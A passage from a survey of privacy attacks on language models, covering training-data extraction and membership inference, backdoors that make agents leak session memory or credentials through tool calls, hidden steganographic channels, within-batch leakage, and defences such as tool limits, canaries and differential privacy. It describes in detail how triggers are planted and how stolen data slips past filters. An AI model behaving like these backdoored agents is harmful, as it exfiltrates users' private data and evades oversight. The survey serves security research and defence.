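| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
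| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Open-LLaMA-7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

The results on film reviews show that DPO doesn't always leak much. Preferring positive text is an easy rule to learn, and Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. Learning the rule makes memorising individual reviews less necessary. There is no equally simple rule for choosing the better answer to a programming question.

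PPO's privacy advantage came without an obvious loss of quality. On Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B got a higher average reward with PPO than with DPO, and the two methods did about equally well on measures of text quality.

These AUC figures don't measure how confidently an attacker could claim that a particular person's data was in the training set. On Wen and colleagues' untampered model, the AUC was high, but the attack identified few members under a strict limit on false positives. The test also needs the model's probabilities and a reference model, though the reference doesn't have to be the exact starting model. With a related model of a different size, the AUC on Stack Exchange was still between 0.86 and 0.88.

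Pappu and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured how often models reproduced their training data. Models were much less likely to memorise preference data through RLHF than through direct fine-tuning on it. Identity preference optimisation, a close relative of DPO, also led to more copying than RLHF did. But most examples that a model had memorised during supervised fine-tuning stayed memorised after RLHF.

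### How ChatGPT came to recite its training data

A model can retain memorised text even when alignment makes that text hard to extract. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first tried ordinary extraction prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the researchers' nine-terabyte collection of web text. The share was about 0.85% for a less conversational version of the model.

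Researchers found that asking a chat model to repeat a single word indefinitely could make it stop behaving like an assistant. After a few hundred repetitions, it would start writing other text, much of it nonsense but some of it training data. This divergence attack made the model produce training data about 150 times as often as when it behaved normally.

Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 different passages, including poems, code and a real person's email signature with contact details. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in their web collection. They estimated that an attacker who spent more could extract about a gigabyte of text.

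The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages the chat model had written during the attack and gave both the chat model and the less conversational version everything except the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed only 3.5% exactly, while the other version completed 75%. The two had probably gone through different fine-tuning, so the passages both had memorised most likely came from their shared pretraining. The chat model's low score also shows that a standard memorisation test could have badly overestimated its privacy.

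Nasr and colleagues suspect that the repeated word acted like the marker that separates documents in pretraining. OpenAI didn't let users enter that marker. In a test on LLaMA 7B, the model's internal response to a token came to resemble its response to the start-of-text marker as the token repeated. If the explanation is right, the attack resembles Barbero and colleagues' method, except that it accidentally imitated the marker. An unusual input switched the model to a different kind of text even though nobody had planted a backdoor.

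The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They worked with OpenAI to mitigate it and knew of no other production model on which the attack worked. Other people noticed the strange behaviour in early August but didn't realise that the model was reciting its training data.

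## Triggers that leak what users give a deployed model

An attacker can also use a backdoor to steal data that didn't exist during training. The target is whatever the deployed model reads, such as a user's prompt, earlier conversations, documents that a service looks up, or files and the credentials stored in them. The model doesn't have to memorise this data because it is already in the context.

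The attacker only has to teach the model what to do with the text. The capital-city backdoor already worked a little like this, since it repeated whichever wrong capital the user suggested. For a leak, the poisoned examples are

$$D_p=\{\big((\tau(x_j),\,c_j),\;a(c_j)\big)\}_{j=1}^{m},$$

where $\tau(x_j)$ is a request containing the trigger, $c_j$ is an invented piece of private context, and $a(c_j)$ is an action that passes it on. Training on enough invented contexts teaches the rule $a$, and the deployed model then applies the rule to real ones. Cleaning the training set or training with differential privacy doesn't protect that real text, because it was never in the training set.

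### A topic as trigger and a tool call as exit

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) introduces Back-Reveal, an attack in which the user's topic triggers the backdoor and a web request sends out the user's data. The attack targets agents, which are models connected to tools such as web search. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call naming the tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs it. Many agents also have a session memory that stores the user's name, location, contact details and past conversations.

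The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant, such as one for people who look after relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is a combination of one to five words that these people would naturally use, in any position in the question. When the words appear, the model reads the session memory, sends the contents to the attacker's server, and then answers the question helpfully. The researchers trained this behaviour with 2,500 examples for each combination, mixed with ordinary examples.

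They tested Qwen2.5-7B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and AI coursework. For every combination of model, subject and trigger length, they sent 1,000 questions containing the trigger and counted a success if the model read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server. Success rates ranged from 94.3% to 98.8%. They give no rate for untampered models, but those models would not have the attacker's address, so the backdoor must account for practically all the successes. The user data was synthetic, and the tools ran in an isolated test environment.

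Longer triggers worked more reliably and caused fewer false alarms. On 5,000 general questions, one-word triggers set off the backdoor by mistake in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases, and two-word triggers in 0.2% to 0.3%. General questions are an easy test, since few concern livestreaming or dementia. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%.

The attacker's server also sends text back, so the attacker has some influence over the rest of the conversation. If the memory doesn't include the user's location, the returned text can lead the model to bring it up, and the next request can carry the user's reply. Zhang and Pei calculated the effect of several turns instead of observing it in real conversations. They assumed an invented profile of ten details, with each successful turn leaking two. A turn succeeds if the backdoor fires (97.0%) and the server's text gets past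 the filter on retrieved material (81.2% with the stricter of the two they tested), so about 79% of turns succeed. Five turns would then leak 7.9 details on average, close to the 7.8 they report.

That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that the user keeps answering. Zhang and Pei estimate that it falls to 5.2 details if there is a 75% chance at each turn that the conversation continues with the trigger still in place, and to 0.8 if the chance is 25%. But the formula they print for these cases doesn't reproduce the figures, and gives only about five details even with full cooperation. Several turns would probably leak more than a single turn, but how much more depends on how users respond, which nobody has tested.

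The filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let through about 99% of the server's replies when the replies contained only relevant information. Both filters inspect incoming text, but the stolen details leave in the outgoing request.

### Returning retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, retrieved documents become part of the prompt, so a backdoor can make the model copy them too. He et al. attacked a connected database this way, using a trigger that made the model repeat retrieved records instead of refusing. An attacker can reach other parts of the collection by changing the question. The prompt-repeating trigger that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted during pretraining might have a similar effect.

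How much such a backdoor exposes depends on whose access rights the search uses. The attacker gets nothing new if the service searches only documents the user is allowed to open. But if it searches everything and relies on the model to withhold restricted documents, the backdoor removes the only safeguard. An attacker who can't use the service would need a victim to set off the trigger and a tool call to send the documents out, as in Back-Reveal.

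Attackers can also plant instructions in the document collection, where an untampered model may read and follow them. This attack is called prompt injection, and checking the model's weights or training data would not reveal it.

### Hiding data in ordinary text

A company might notice Back-Reveal by inspecting its agent's outgoing requests. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no such requests, because the model hides private data in text that the victim publishes or sends on purpose. For instance, if a company used the model to write reports from confidential notes, the attacker would only have to read the reports. The model hides data during normal use, so this privacy backdoor has no trigger phrase.

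The model hides the secret in its choice of words. Training divides the vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1. The model picks each token from the group that matches the next binary digit of the secret, and anyone who knows the groups can read the digits back. With $2^n$ groups, each token carries $n$ digits, but each extra digit halves the number of tokens available at every step, which makes the text worse.

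Meier and colleagues tested 32-bit secrets, each long enough for four letters, hidden in the first 32 tokens of an answer. The table gives their results for fully fine-tuned models on secrets the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Prompts | Digits correct | Whole secret correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Used in training | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 8B | New | 97.1% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Used in training | 96.3% | 78.0% |
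| Ministral 8B | New | 92.1% | 59.7% |

The abstract presents 87% as the accuracy on new prompts, but the detailed results give that figure for prompts used in training. An attacker can't predict a victim's prompts, so the 56% to 60% accuracy on new prompts is a better estimate of how well the attack would work in practice. Combining three outputs by majority vote raised accuracy above 97%, though the victim would have to release three texts that carry the same secret.

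The capacity is small, since a 16-digit card number at eight binary digits per character would take 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words of English. The test was also easier than real use because every prompt put the secret at the start and labelled it, whereas a model summarising a long contract would first have to select the part worth stealing.

The tampering also had visible effects. The Llama model lost 11.3% of its performance on two general benchmarks. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama lost up to 19.4% and Ministral up to 55.3%. Readers who knew that some texts might come from a tampered model classified about 80% of texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They could often recognize the tampered model's text by its odd spelling and capitalization. The abstract's claim that the models can evade human detection is therefore plausible only for readers who have no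 reason to suspect tampering.

### Reading another customer's answer

Online services usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of their hardware. Each answer should depend only on its own request. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tampered model can send one user's answer to another user.

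The attacker tampers with the model's architecture, the sequence of mathematical operations that turns input into output, by adding a few operations near the start. One checks whether a request begins with the trigger, and if it does, the others copy data from one position in the batch to another. An attacker with an ordinary account can then submit the trigger and receive an answer meant for somebody else. The same method can also replace the victim's answer with one the attacker chose. Küchler and colleagues didn't measure success rates for either version, because the copying is a fixed operation that runs whenever the trigger appears.

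Stealing the victim's question takes an extra step, in which the added operations change the model's internal calculations so that its answer begins by repeating the question. This step is less certain, so the researchers tested it on three models, trying several layers in each. In one version of the test, with the best layer, Gemma-2B repeated the question 88% of the time, Apertus-8B 99% and Qwen2-VL-2B 100%, compared with 5% to 8% for the untampered models. Some layers worked badly, but an attacker could try them all before releasing the model.

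The attacker normally can't choose who else is in the batch, so it is hard to spy on a particular person. Küchler and colleagues think an attacker would more likely collect whatever data happens to be in the batch. They expect the main risk to come from third parties who convert models to other formats or share altered copies. They expect less risk from employees of the large developers, because colleagues review their code.

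Their proposed defence traces where information can flow before anyone uses the model. The checker gives each user in the batch a number and attaches a pair of labels to every value in the calculation, recording the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

$$(a_1,b_1)\star(a_2,b_2)=\big(\min(a_1,a_2),\,\max(b_1,b_2)\big).$$

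A value that depends only on user 3 has the label $(3,3)$. Adding a value from user 7 gives $(3,7)$, and the unequal numbers mean that two users' data has mixed. The model's weights have the neutral label $(+\infty,-\infty)$, so multiplying user 3's data by a weight leaves the label at $(3,3)$. Combining more values can only lower the first number or raise the second, so mixed data stays marked as mixed. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, the checker has proved that no user's data can reach another's answer through the model's operations.

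Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 Hugging Face repositories. It proved 361 safe and found leakage between users in 269. The other 1,050 got neither verdict, partly because the checker doesn't support every operation and requires all array sizes to be known in advance. Each proof covers only the input sizes that the researchers checked. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

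The 269 leaks were accidental. They came from dynamic quantisation, which saves computing time by rounding each number to one of 256 levels. The affected files set these levels using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If all values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If another user's request produces a value of 10, the gap grows to about 0.043, and everyone's numbers round differently. An attacker could in principle learn something about other requests from these changes, but Küchler and colleagues think doing so would be difficult.

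### Coding agents that hand over credentials

Coding agents are an attractive target because they can read a programmer's files and run commands. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed that about $8 of fine-tuning could backdoor one. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 ordinary examples and 125 poisoned ones, which took about two and a half hours, and then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model downloaded and ran a program that sent the project's credential files to the researchers' server.

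ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the backdoor fired in all 50 tests with the trigger and that the model behaved correctly in all 50 without it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a simpler task, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough for a success rate of 75% to 98%. Abliterated models are models that someone has altered to remove their refusals. Many people download them from strangers, as Schneier (2026) also noted when he drew attention to the experiment in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*.

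The model contained only the program's web address, so even months after the victim downloaded the model, the attacker could change what the program stole. Inspecting the weights could not reveal what the program would do.

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe Microsoft research on the same kind of threat. They warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. That program can read any file the agent's user can. Hu and colleagues had reached a similar result by poisoning pretraining text, and Zhan and colleagues trained coding models to upload a credentials file.

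An attacker may be able to add a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The researchers found that advanced AI agents could identify the abnormal edits.

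### Demonstrations and real incidents

All of the attacks above are demonstrations on invented or planted data. There seems to be no published account of a real attacker stealing private data through a backdoor in a model's weights. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the Lazarus technique in the wild. In October 2026, The Datatech Times reported that the security company Pillar Security had exposed BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight models, but the announcement is not by itself evidence of theft.

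The closest real cases involve files distributed with models. On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traced them to two attackers. Both had altered the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. One attacker's template responded to a trigger phrase by adding a hidden instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other attacker's template led the model to show users a command that would start malware hidden in the same file.

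These templates act much like backdoors, although nobody trained the behaviour into the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) had already demonstrated the method without changing the model's weights. The malware Düzgün found gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, which would be enough to steal files. But the download count doesn't show how many people ran the malware or whether anyone lost data, and one person may have downloaded a file several times.

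Ordinary malware is a more established threat than model backdoors to the people who build and use agents. Two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package carried a program designed to steal login tokens for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension that another attacker published under the Claude Code name to install a lasting remote login. Neither attack required tampering with a model, and an attacker who can already get victims to install software does not need the added complication of a model backdoor.

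The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring. A backdoored model answers normally, and a theft like the one in Back-Reveal leaves little trace in its answers. Victims who don't record their agents' tool calls might never learn that the model was responsible.

### What limits on tools, networks and credentials can prevent

An agent can leak only what it can read, and only through a channel that reaches the attacker. Developers can restrict both without knowing whether the model has a backdoor or what its trigger is.

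Restricting an agent to a short list of approved sites blocks Back-Reveal's request to an unknown server. It also blocks the download in ProjectDiscovery's attack, unless the download's source is on the list. The protection is weaker if the list includes large sites where anyone can post files or receive messages. Zhang and Pei therefore also recommend checking the contents of outgoing requests, especially for data from session memory, and limiting how much data a tool can send.

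They also suggest separating permission to read private memory from permission to send data out. For example, an agent could search the web freely until it opened the user's stored details, and after that would need the user's approval for each request. This would interrupt the sequence Back-Reveal depends on, whatever the trigger. It would also be inconvenient, because useful tasks such as booking an appointment combine private details with outside requests too. Users who see many approval prompts may also stop reading them. Zhang and Pei didn't test any of these measures.

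Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what a backdoor can steal. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* advises companies to check whether their agents have a developer's full credentials or run under restricted accounts. It lists access to files, the command line, the network and stored credentials among the permissions that are dangerous in combination. An agent that fixes one project doesn't need credentials for the company's other systems. If it has only a temporary credential for that project, a backdoor can expose only that project, and the stolen credential soon stops working. The same restrictions reduce the damage from prompt injection, so they are worthwhile even if the model hasn't been tampered with.

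Permissions can't stop every leak. A model like the one in *TrojanStego* needs no tools or network access, because the victim voluntarily shares its output. Keeping secrets out of the prompt would prevent this leak, as would having another model rewrite the output, if it changed enough words. Batch leakage happens inside the model's calculations, before any tool is involved. To prevent it, a service has to check the architecture or process each customer's requests in a separate batch, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

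## Comparison with membership inference, data extraction and attribute inference

A backdoor requires someone to first alter the training data, the weights or the code, whereas membership inference, data extraction and attribute inference do not. The attacker can then choose what the model does and can reach data that was never in the training set.

| | Membership inference | Data extraction | Attribute inference | Backdoor |
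|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The suspected record and access to the finished model, usually including probabilities | Access to the finished model | Text the person wrote and any capable model | Some control over training data, weights or code, then usually a way to query the model or receive data from it |
| When it begins and ends | After training | After training | Whenever the attacker has the text | Begins before or during training and ends after it |
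| What it reveals | Whether the record was in the data | The text of training records | A trait such as age or location | Whatever the payload discloses, which may be nothing private |
| Whether it needs memorisation | Yes, at least a faint trace | Yes | No | Only if it targets training data |

Membership inference is weakest against pretraining data. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* cites a finding that these attacks perform much worse on large models trained for only about one pass over a huge dataset. Membership inference can still help with data extraction, where the attacker has to separate real records from invented ones. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, built several membership tests into an extraction attack to measure how useful they are.

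Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate attribute inference with a comment that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, paying 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea), and coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. A model can infer that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is around 30.

For systems that classify or predict, the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. Backdoors in language models don't always require control of the inputs. In Back-Reveal, for instance, victims trigger the backdoor themselves by asking about a certain topic.

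### One study of all four attacks

Makhlouf and colleagues tested all four attacks, but on different models and data. Unlike most of the membership tests described so far, theirs were meant to detect whether a document was in the database that a model searches for answers, so the model didn't need to have memorised it.

One test gave the system part of a document, such as a question, and measured how closely the answer matched the rest. The AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.895 across four question-answering datasets. The experiments also varied the prompt style and the database search method, but these comparisons are hard to interpret because six runs of what should have been the same basic set-up gave AUCs from 0.620 to 0.690. That spread of 0.070 is larger than the 0.054 difference across the four prompt styles.

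In a second test, the system had to fill in hard-to-guess words that were masked in a document. With ten masked words, the AUC was above 0.99 for Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.71 for Mistral. The search found the document every time it was in the database, so the difference came from how the models answered.

For attribute inference, the researchers tested ten models on 525 synthetic conversations. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% across models. On average, the models identified gender correctly 86.8% of the time and age, to within five years, 38.9% of the time. Gemma-4-12B, one of the ten models, also judged the free-text answers. A model may favour its own phrasing, so Gemma-4-12B's lead over the larger Qwen3-14B is not very reliable.

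The extraction experiment is the most informative about training data because the researchers checked the outputs against real records. They used seven models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes the Enron emails. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appeared in both the original emails and the Pile, then sent each model 5,000 prompts at a time.

When prompted for contact details, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced about 1,632 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 (1.7%) were on the Enron list. It also produced 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were real. An earlier study had reported 245 email addresses from the same model and number of prompts, but Makhlouf and colleagues' result suggests that the model may have invented most of those. Their count is a minimum, since a real address from elsewhere in the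 Pile would not be on the Enron list.

Prompting with a blank email header worked much better than asking for an address. Given the blank header, GPT-J-6B produced 374 real addresses per run, almost as many as the 413 it produced when given the opening words of real training emails. Larger models leaked more addresses. In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data, the blank header recovered 6 real addresses from the 160-million-parameter model and 263 from the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

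Repetition made an even larger difference. The table combines all 63 runs, which produced 315,000 outputs in total.

| Times the address appeared in training | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

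The rate barely rises until an address has appeared more than a dozen times. Addresses in email signatures can easily pass that point, because every reply copies them. The model may not have memorised every recovered address, since it can sometimes produce a real person's address by combining a company's format with a common name.

For the backdoor test, the researchers poisoned four models using the BadNets method. They trained each model on 400 harmful requests with a trigger word, paired with compliant answers, and 400 without the trigger, paired with refusals. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't refuse a new harmful request containing the trigger. Success rates were 95.2% for GPT-2, 89.5% for Llama-2-7B, 89.1% for Mistral-7B and 85.7% for TinyLlama.

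These rates measure compliance with harmful requests. They are not evidence of leakage, because the payload disclosed no private data. The study also gives no rates for untampered models. This is a particular problem for GPT-2, which OpenAI released without safety training and which may rarely have refused anything before the poisoning. After the poisoning, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B still complied with about a fifth of harmful requests that had no trigger.

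### Why success rates from different studies can't be ranked

The percentages alone can be misleading about which attack is the greater threat to privacy. The backdoor had a success rate of at least 85.7% but revealed nobody's data. The extraction attack recovered 1,843 real addresses, even though it recovered at most 26.9% of addresses.

Makhlouf and colleagues warn that the scores for the four attacks measure different things. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 in a membership test and about 50% accuracy for gender if the options are male and female. It is much less accurate for age and would recover almost no phone numbers. For a backdoor, the baseline is how often the untampered model already behaves as the attacker wants.

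The same attack can also look strong by one measure and weak by another, as it did by AUC and true positive rate on Wen and colleagues' untampered model.

Even when a test has a low false positive rate, how far an attacker can trust a positive result depends on what share of the suspected records were in the training data. Suppose an attacker uses Wen and colleagues' poisoned model, which identified 87.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If half of the suspected records are members, about 99% of the positive results will be correct. If the attacker instead tests a million records and only 1,000 are members, the test will correctly identify 874 members and wrongly flag 9,990 other records, so only 8% of the positive results will be correct.

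Studies of privacy backdoors also calculate percentages from different totals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured the share of a private dataset that they recovered, Li and colleagues measured the share of inserted secrets that they recovered, and Panda and colleagues measured the share of attempts that revealed a number. Back-Reveal's success rates are the share of triggered questions that caused a leak.

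A fair ranking of these attacks would need the same model, private data, number of queries and definition of success for each. Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Wen and colleagues, for example, kept the records and the fine-tuning the same, so their results show what poisoning added.

### Are backdoors a fourth class of privacy attack?

Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor is a separate privacy attack or a way to strengthen the other attacks. Makhlouf and colleagues count it as one of four main privacy attacks. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists it beside membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion, which reconstructs data from a model's outputs or internal calculations. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) also classes backdoors as privacy attacks but notes that they may produce biased or harmful output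 instead of private data.

These classifications are too broad. Ma and colleagues' example backdoors change a model's output without disclosing anything. Makhlouf and colleagues' summary lists the objective of a backdoor as "output manipulation" and the level of leakage as not applicable. They suggest that a backdoor could set off data extraction, but they didn't test this.

The alternative view goes back to Tramèr and colleagues, who used poisoning to strengthen membership inference, attribute inference and extraction. Wen and colleagues later strengthened membership inference by changing the starting weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore covers privacy backdoors under membership inference. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) gives privacy backdoors a separate entry, but its example is also an attack that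 makes fine-tuning leak more.

An ordinary backdoor trigger doesn't necessarily strengthen membership inference. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Without tampering, membership inference had an AUC of 0.60. A BadNets backdoor lowered it to 0.57, while Tramèr and colleagues' method, which adds mislabelled copies of the target examples to the training data, raised it to 0.92.

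Mislabelled copies contradict the target picture's label, so the model treats the picture as an exception, and the model's loss on it depends heavily on whether it was in the training data. Pictures with a trigger form a separate group inside the network and leave its response to normal pictures almost unchanged, which also helps make a backdoor hard to notice. The BadNets model classified 90.9% of test pictures correctly, the same as the clean model, while the mislabelled copies reduced accuracy to 85.9%.

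Goto and colleagues conclude that backdoors can't assist membership inference, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim about triggers like the ones they tested. Two of their four backdoor methods never worked properly, and they didn't test language models. Wen and colleagues poisoned models without a trigger, directly changing the loss on the target records. Those models leaked far more about membership, with little loss of general performance.

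The cases can be sorted by what an attacker could have learned without the tampering. Wen and colleagues' attack strengthens membership inference, because an attacker could already identify some members of the training data from the untampered model. The secret instruction likewise strengthens data extraction, since untampered models also returned some private queries.

Data traps and the tampered code from Li and colleagues are harder to classify. The attacker ends up with training records, as in any extraction attack, but the tampering stores those records in the model instead of making records it had already memorized easier to extract.

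The view that backdoors are a separate class of attack fits best when the model receives the private data after training. Back-Reveal, *TrojanStego* and the attack that sends one customer's answer to another don't strengthen membership inference or data extraction, because the text they steal was never in the training set. A backdoor would also add little to attribute inference, because an attacker who already has someone's text can analyse it with any model. If only the deployed model could read the text, the backdoor could send the attacker the text itself.

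Much of the disagreement comes from treating a method and its result as the same kind of thing. A backdoor is a way to control a model, while membership inference, data extraction and attribute inference describe what someone learns, so one attack can belong to two categories. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning of generative models under both integrity and privacy, explaining that the same technique can serve different goals. Under this approach, the backdoor in Makhlouf and colleagues' experiment would not count as a privacy attack, but one that sent out a user's files would.

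### Canaries as a test for leaks

Developers can use membership inference on their own models to measure leakage before release. Vassilev and colleagues describe audits in which a developer adds invented records, called canaries, to the training data and then looks for signs of them in the model's output. Because the records are invented, the test exposes nobody's personal details.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 fake records and puts a random half of them in the training set. After training, a membership test flags 300 of the 500 included records and 5 of the 500 left out. The true positive rate is 60% at a 1% false positive rate, so the model leaks information about records of this kind.

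Canaries are deliberately unusual, and Vassilev and colleagues say that strong ones may give better estimates of leakage than membership tests on ordinary records. A poor result on a canary test proves that the model leaks data, but a good result is only partly reassuring, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Repeating each canary many times could also overstate the risk to records that appear once.

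Defenders can use data extraction as well, for example to expose a backdoor by recovering the poisoned examples behind it.

### Planted responses that prove a dataset was used

The owner of a dataset can plant a backdoor in it to find out whether someone trained a model on it. The owner adds a secret prompt and response to the data, then checks whether the model answers the prompt with that response. Goto and colleagues regard such backdoors as closer to watermarks than to privacy attacks. But a developer could defeat the check by blocking any output that copies the training data.

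Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found a way to plant a response that never appears in the data. The owner chooses a secret prompt $x_s$ and a secret response $y_s$, both made of random tokens, and leaves them out of the dataset. The owner then writes other texts $x_p$ that have a similar effect on training, by maximising

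$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s)\big],\;\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(x_p)\big]\Big).$$

The two gradients show how training on the secret pair and training on the planted text would change the weights. The cosine between them is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. When it is high, training on the planted text moves the model towards giving the secret response, even though neither the secret prompt nor the response is in the training data. The owner has to calculate the gradients on their own model, which stands in for the developer's.

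To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the most likely tokens at each position of the response. Suppose the model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the owner can see the top $\ell$. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, its list can't depend on the owner's random choice of secret token, so the chance that the token is on the list is exactly $\ell/V$. With the top 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136, this is about 1 in 2,457.

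For a response of $n$ tokens, the probability of at least $k$ matches by chance is

$$P(T\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}.$$

If the owner tests 20 secret tokens and finds only three on the model's lists, the probability is already about one in 13 million.

This is a membership test for a whole dataset. An ordinary membership test has to estimate what the loss on a record would be if the model had never seen it, which is difficult without a comparable model that wasn't trained on that record. Here the owner can calculate the false positive rate exactly, without knowing how the developer trained the model. The test also works without the model repeating any of its training text, so blocking copied passages wouldn't prevent detection. But the calculation assumes the owner chose the response before seeing the model's predictions,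 and a sceptical developer could reasonably ask for proof of that.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch on data in which planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. On the largest model, four secret responses of five tokens each gave a probability of about $10^{-55}$ that the matches were due to chance. A test based on the loss of ordinary canaries gave about $10^{-15}$ and needed the model's full probabilities. The planted text did not significantly affect benchmark scores.

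It also worked when the owner's model and the developer's model were different sizes, although both used the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The researchers don't know whether it would work if the tokenisers differed.

The main practical weakness is that the planted text looks like nonsense. A standard quality filter flagged all of it, so a developer who cleaned the data would probably remove it without looking for it. The planted texts also appeared more than once in the training data, so removing duplicates would probably weaken the effect. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the secret would survive fine-tuning and alignment training.

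They also acknowledge that someone could use the same method to plant harmful behaviour. Searching the training data for the trigger or the payload would then find nothing, because neither would be there.

The method is of limited use to people worried about their own records. It can show that a developer used a dataset, but not that the model retains a particular person's details. The owner also must plant the text before publishing the dataset, so the method can't help with text that is already online.

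## Differential privacy and other protections applied during training

Attacks on training data work because individual records leave a detectable mark on the finished model. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on the size of that mark. A developer can apply it without knowing whether the starting weights contain a backdoor or which records an attacker wants.

Training with differential privacy adds random noise, so the same data can produce many different models. Let $M(D)$ be the result of training on a dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be a dataset that differs from $D$ by one record. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

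$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$. If it is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. A small extra allowance, $\delta$, is set to 0.00001 in Feng and Tramèr's experiments. The limit also holds for malicious starting weights, provided the publisher chose them without seeing the private data.

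### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an attacker inspects the finished model and says whether a certain record was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker says yes. If the record was in the data, the probability of a yes is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

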